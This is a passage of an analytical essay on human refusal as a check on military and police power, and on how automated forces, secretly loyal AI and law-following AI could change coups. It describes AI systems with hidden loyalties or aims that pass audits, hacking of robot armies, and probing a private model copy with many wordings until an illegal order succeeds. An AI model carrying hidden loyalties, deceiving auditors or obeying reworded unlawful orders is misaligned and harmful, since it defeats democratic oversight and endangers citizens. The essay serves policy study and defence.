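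The convention also has no inspectors or court of its own. Punishment is mostly up to each state, and the experts' elements state only that responsibility can't pass to a machine. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor would struggle to convict an officer who honestly relied on a system his army had approved.

The law already gives soldiers some protection when they refuse orders. International humanitarian law requires them to disobey manifestly unlawful ones. American military law punishes disobedience only when the order was lawful, but courts presume that an order is lawful unless it is plainly criminal, so a soldier who refuses risks being wrong. The best-known description of the test comes from an Israeli court, which said in 1958 that a soldier must refuse when illegality flies over an order like a black flag. The case arose from the killings at Kafr Qasim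 two years earlier, when border police shot nearly 50 villagers for breaking a curfew that they hadn't heard about.

An order to approve a name on a screen has no "black flag" marking it as manifestly unlawful. If superiors tell an officer in Gaza to approve 100 names from a list that is 90% correct, he can expect about ten to be wrong, but he doesn't know which ten, and each name taken alone is probably right. The law on unlawful orders applies to one order at a time, so it gives him little support for objecting to the whole list.

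Some courts have protected broader objections. In 2003 Florian Pfaff, a German major, refused to work on a military software project because he thought it might support the invasion of Iraq. A military court demoted him to captain. In 2005 Germany's Federal Administrative Court overturned that judgment and held that freedom of conscience protected his refusal, even though his work was only indirectly connected to the use of weapons. Xu Qinxian also appealed to his own judgement but received no such protection in Beijing.

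Modest rules might help operators more than a right to refuse and then defend themselves in court. An army could require the screen to show the evidence behind each target, set a minimum time for reviewing it, ban quotas, and let an analyst send a target back without giving reasons. It could also cancel any strike that nobody approves in time. The experts' elements call for measures against automation bias but don't specify any of these.

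### Police and surveillance

Neither Directive 3000.09 nor the Geneva talks would have covered the soldiers facing crowds in 1989. The directive governs the American military's weapons, not those of the police. The convention applies to armed conflicts, and its amended text expressly excludes riots and other internal disturbances. A government could therefore accept a strict protocol on autonomous weapons and still put armed robots on its own streets, restrained only by human rights law and its own courts. The directive and the convention also don't cover unarmed surveillance systems such as IJOP.

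International standards for the police are clearer about refusing orders. Under the UN's 1990 principles on the use of force and firearms, governments must not punish officers who refuse an order to use force that would break the principles, or who report colleagues for using such force. The principles aren't a treaty, and they don't appear to have helped anyone in Iran in January 2026.

For surveillance, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to a rule on human control. Once its requirements for high-risk systems apply, two trained people will have to separately confirm a remote facial recognition match before anyone acts on it. But national law can exempt the police where it considers this disproportionate, and the Act doesn't apply to military or national-security uses. A second check also adds little if both people see only the same blurred photograph. In Xinjiang, officials let hardly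 anyone go free even after checking people in person.

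## Whether fully automated forces could do without people's consent

Laws that protect soldiers who refuse unlawful orders do little good in an army without soldiers. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar think such armies are possible, and that one person could use them to seize a country without any human supporters. Their argument, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), has four steps:

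1. Rulers need many people. Soldiers supply force, officials carry out decisions, and workers keep the economy going.
2. Advanced AI could replace people in all three roles.
3. The replacements could be loyal to one person or a small group, meaning that they would carry out that person's orders even when the orders were illegal.
4. Nobody the ruler needed could then refuse, so an old check on seizing power would disappear.

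Rulers now depend on people, and the forecast that machines could replace those people assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in weapons development, strategy and hacking, along with robots that can do everything a soldier does. In April 2025 Forethought, a research institute, said AI was far from this level, but that many researchers and industry leaders thought it might get there within five or ten years. Armies already automate some of the work, as Ukraine does with drones, but its drones can't hold ground.

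The danger of military AI being loyal to a few people partly exists today, because current systems follow instructions and leave their operators responsible for obeying the law. This is less dangerous while an army needs thousands of operators. A president could demand that robot soldiers obey him as commander-in-chief, which Tom Davidson said might be legal under current US law in the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The head of an AI company could instead build a secret loyalty into the company's AI systems, which would train it into each new generation until the army bought one. Someone might also hack the army's robots, or build a private force in automated factories.

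### From a hundred people to five

Suppose an order needs the cooperation of 100 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all 100 cooperate is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. If automation cuts the number to five, the chance rises to 0.95⁵, or 77%.

This calculation assumes that nobody can replace a person who refuses, but China's leadership had substitutes for General Xu. If each of the hundred people has one substitute, who also refuses 5% of the time, the order succeeds 78% of the time. Substitutes therefore help the ruler about as much as cutting the number of people needed from a hundred to five.

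The calculation also assumes that people refuse independently, but they often refuse for the same reason. For example, nine orders in ten might seem routine, with only one person in 1,000 refusing, while the tenth seems outrageous and 49% refuse. The average refusal rate is still about 5%, but an order that needs 100 people now succeeds 81% of the time, and one that needs five succeeds 90% of the time. A group of 100 would almost certainly stop the outrageous order, and five people picked at random would stop it 97% of the time. Needing only five people is dangerous mainly because the ruler can choose them. If 49 people in a group of 100 would refuse, he only has to find five of the other 51.

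A coup leader doesn't need the support of every unit. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers want to avoid fighting one another and so side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that the generals support them. Or they gather the senior officers, declare that everyone has agreed, and see whether anyone objects.

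Suppose an army has 100 units, each with a 15% chance of joining a coup, and ten are enough if the rest do nothing. At least ten will join about 94% of the time. If the chance were 1%, ten would almost never join. Established democracies are closer to the 1% case, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Automation could supply the ten units that plotters can't recruit today. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if 10% of the machines were secretly loyal to its leader and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

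### Repairs, power and chips

Robots need repairs, electricity and spare parts, so a ruler who replaced soldiers with robots could depend instead on the people who provide these. For example, if 10,000 robot soldiers each needed two hours of maintenance a day, the work would require 2,500 technicians working eight hours a day, and they could go on strike.

A strike by the technicians who repair military robots would probably come too late to stop a coup. If the robots could run for a month on spare parts already in store, a three-day coup would be over before the strike had any effect. Technicians may also be less likely than soldiers to refuse, because repairing a robot feels more like ordinary work than shooting into a crowd does.

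Workers' refusal would matter more in the following years. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one after discontent spread through society, because the country could not function well without other people's cooperation. He expects sufficiently powerful AI to replace those people too. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which might fall below $1 with mass production. The estimate is little help in predicting when a robot will be able to repair a power line, and Forethought accepts that robots would need significant technical progress to match people at every task.

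Advanced chips would be especially hard for one ruler to control, because making them takes companies in several countries. Forethought suggests keeping the supply chain international for this reason. An embargo would prevent a ruler from replacing his machines or adding to them, but it wouldn't stop the ones he already had, just as Anthropic could not switch off the Pentagon's copies of Claude.

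Taking power requires much less automation than keeping it without people's consent. A coup needs enough armed machines for only a few days, but a ruler who wanted to ignore the whole population would need machines to run farms, ports and power stations for years.

Partial automation could shift power long before full automation. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff, and cheap AI could let them investigate every opponent for minor offences. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that as AI replaces officials, nobody will be left to refuse unlawful orders or carry them out slowly. An AI adviser that most officers used could also tell all of them at once that a coup had already succeeded.

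If an army is only partly automated, its human soldiers could still defeat a coup. If 90 of an army's 100 battalions are human and can talk to each other, they may realise that they greatly outnumber the ten automated ones. The plotters would have to cut off the human battalions' communications or send them false messages, at least until the coup appeared to have succeeded.

### Rivals and hackers

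Forethought accepts that taking over a country would still be hard if everyone had similar AI, because people could keep each other in check. But it expects access to AI to become more concentrated. Rising costs may drive out developers, governments may merge AI projects, and the first company to automate AI research might pull far ahead.

By its own account, the Pentagon was replacing Claude with rivals' models without much trouble in mid-2026, so no single supplier had become irreplaceable, at least for the models it bought. But competition between suppliers restrains the head of one company more than it restrains a president, who can give the work to whichever company complies. A rival's AI in a data centre also can't stop robots outside a parliament unless it controls weapons or can disable the robots.

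Competition between countries may make a coup easier. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from CIGI, a Canadian think tank, notes that President Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy promises American dominance in autonomous weapons. A government that fears a rival's robot army has reason to deploy its own before properly checking whose orders the robots would follow.

Hackers could deprive a ruler of a machine army, but a coup leader could also use hacking to seize one. Suppose an army has five types of robot, and each has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that a particular attacker can exploit. If the flaws are independent, the attacker has about a 0.03% chance of being able to take over all five types. If all five run the same software and share its flaws, the chance is 20%. Forethought thinks shared flaws could become common if one developer's AI designed most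 of an army's weapons in a hurry.

A ruler may also struggle to tell whether his machines are loyal to him. Their maker might have given them a secret loyalty, or they might have aims of their own that training failed to remove. A ruler without human soldiers would have nobody to fall back on if he misjudged the machines' loyalty. This gives even a president who wants more power a reason to let someone else inspect them.

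### Rules, divided control and audits

Forethought wants limits on governments' use of AI to be written into law, contracts with suppliers, and the "model specs" that describe how an AI system should behave. It tentatively suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens at home, so that only human soldiers could deal with an uprising. Such a rule would protect crowds like those in Leipzig and Beijing, but robots could still help a coup by surrounding a parliament without firing.

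A rule also won't stop someone who can retrain the machines, so Forethought proposes dividing control over them. Each officer could command a small group of robots, or large groups could act only when several people approve, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. These options could give very different amounts of protection. Suppose there are 20 commanders, each with a 15% chance of supporting a coup, and a tenth of the robots is enough to carry it out.

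| Arrangement | Commanders the plotter needs | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| Each commands a twentieth of the robots | 2 | 82% |
| A majority must approve any use at home | 11 | About 1 in 26,000 |

The second figure is far too reassuring if the ruler appoints all 20 commanders, because he will choose people who agree with him. An army also could not hold such a vote while missiles were arriving. Joint approval is more practical for operations at home, where a coup would take place, because there is usually more time.

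Buying weapons from several manufacturers would make it harder for one of them to control the whole army. But the manufacturers would also have to use AI from different developers. If three of them built robots around the same model, its developer could corrupt the robots from all three.

Independent auditors could search for secret loyalties if they had access to a model's inner workings, its training data and the code used to train it. They could also record a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short code computed from its contents, to check later that nobody had altered it. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty that was there from the start. If the AI systems that built the model were already secretly loyal to someone, they might also have prepared it to pass the audit. And if one developer is far ahead, nobody else may have AI capable enough to check its work.

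Forethought also recommends a remote off-switch that people control and that doesn't depend on the AI working properly. Deciding who should hold it is difficult, because that person could also switch off robots defending the government against a coup.

Companies and legislatures are poorly placed to enforce safeguards on how officials use AI. According to Forethought, government contracts often forbid suppliers from keeping data on how officials use their AI, and legislatures often lack access and expertise. A powerful leader preparing a coup could also remove many of the safeguards. Forethought hopes that many potential plotters would act only if an easy opportunity arose. It also argues that powerful people who don't know which of them will end up in control have a shared interest in restraining one another.

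### AI that refuses unlawful orders

A different safeguard would make the machines themselves refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents in government should follow their users' instructions only within the law. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever it benefits the person they serve. In one of their examples, set in 2032, a president struggling in the polls orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge.

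Human soldiers could go to prison for obeying an illegal order, but nobody can meaningfully punish an AI system, as O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*. They therefore want the government to use only AI systems that have already been built to refuse such orders.

A well-designed machine might be more dependable than soldiers. *Warfare* (2026) cites research suggesting that up to 45% of American soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent person. When American soldiers massacred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, a helicopter crew led by Hugh Thompson landed and tried to stop them. In *Military AI*, Probasco and Jang (2025) imagine a drone in Thompson's place. It might show the soldiers that they were attacking civilians, report an officer who ignored its warnings or, at the most extreme, threaten to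 shoot.

But copies of the same AI model don't refuse independently, so an argument that persuades one robot to fire may persuade every robot running that model. Forethought warns that military leaders could use AI to craft legal justifications for this purpose. Leaders might also be able to test different wordings of an order on a private copy of the model first, which they can't do with human officers. If each new wording of an illegal order had a 0.5% chance of working, someone who tried 1,000 wordings would have a 99% chance of finding at least one that worked.

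### Would armies buy it?

*Law-Following AI* expects substantial demand for AI henchmen, systems that would break the law for their users, because legal limits make it harder for users to get what they want. Commanders would also worry about mistaken refusals. If a system wrongly refused 1% of lawful orders, an army that gave it 10,000 lawful orders a day would face 100 wrongful refusals daily, perhaps in the middle of a battle. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that this kind of unreliability can drive a customer away.

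Anthropic has published a "constitution" for Claude that compares refusing to help concentrate power illegitimately with a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that the document covers only the company's general-access models, not military versions. A military version may therefore lack the instruction that would matter most in a coup.

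Armies have reasons to accept some refusals from machines. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) notes that American military AI must already comply with the law, including the ban on indiscriminate attacks, although it is less clear how these duties apply to autonomous weapons. Probasco and Jang add that no commander wants to be responsible for a massacre. A commander might reject a machine that questioned every target but accept one that refused a few plainly criminal orders.

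A legislature could also require the army to use AI that follows the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only if the government can show that the agents follow the law. They recognise that opponents might challenge this as intruding on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch.

### Should a machine judge what is lawful?

AI's ability to reason about law has improved quickly. On LegalBench, a set of legal tests, GPT-4 applied rules correctly 82.2% of the time but recalled them correctly only 59.2%. By spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 had earned several A+ grades on law school exams, according to *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026). But an exam question supplies the facts, whereas a robot soldier may not know whether parliament has approved an emergency. It may also be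 unable to ask a lawyer, because military systems may have to act without communications and faster than a commander can intervene (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026).

Many laws also depend on intent, which *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) says does not apply straightforwardly to AI. This is a smaller problem for a machine that only has to avoid forbidden acts. A robot can follow a rule against firing on unarmed people without anyone deciding whether it has intentions.

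It is harder to decide whose interpretation of the law the machine should follow in a constitutional crisis. Forethought considers three possibilities and finds problems with all of them:

- The machine could follow what the authors of its rules meant, but then the authors could have secret intentions that nobody else had agreed to.
- It could predict what a court or committee would decide, but machines that always deferred to a committee would let the committee stage a coup.
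- It could interpret the text for itself, but then someone might find a loophole that nobody had expected.

Forethought mainly recommends testing the machines in advance on as many strange and controversial cases as possible. Designers could avoid some of these disputes by having machines refuse only manifestly unlawful orders, as soldiers must, and send doubtful ones to a person. In a coup, though, that person might be one of the plotters.

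Machines that obeyed the law perfectly would still not stop a ruler who first changed the law. Davidson describes how leaders pack courts and legislatures with loyalists, and considers Venezuela the best example of a democracy that lost its checks on power this way. The troops sent into Beijing in 1989 were enforcing martial law, so a machine trained only to follow the law might have carried out the same orders.

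Even if most robots refuse illegal orders, that may not be enough to stop a coup. Davidson's reasoning suggests that the plotters could win if 10% of the robots obey them and the other 90% stand still. The law-following robots would have to fight the others, so the army would have to let machines decide when to attack its own forces. Forethought suggests that AI systems should instead alert independent officials when someone asks for help with a coup. Those officials would then need soldiers, or machines that the plotters don't control, to stop it.
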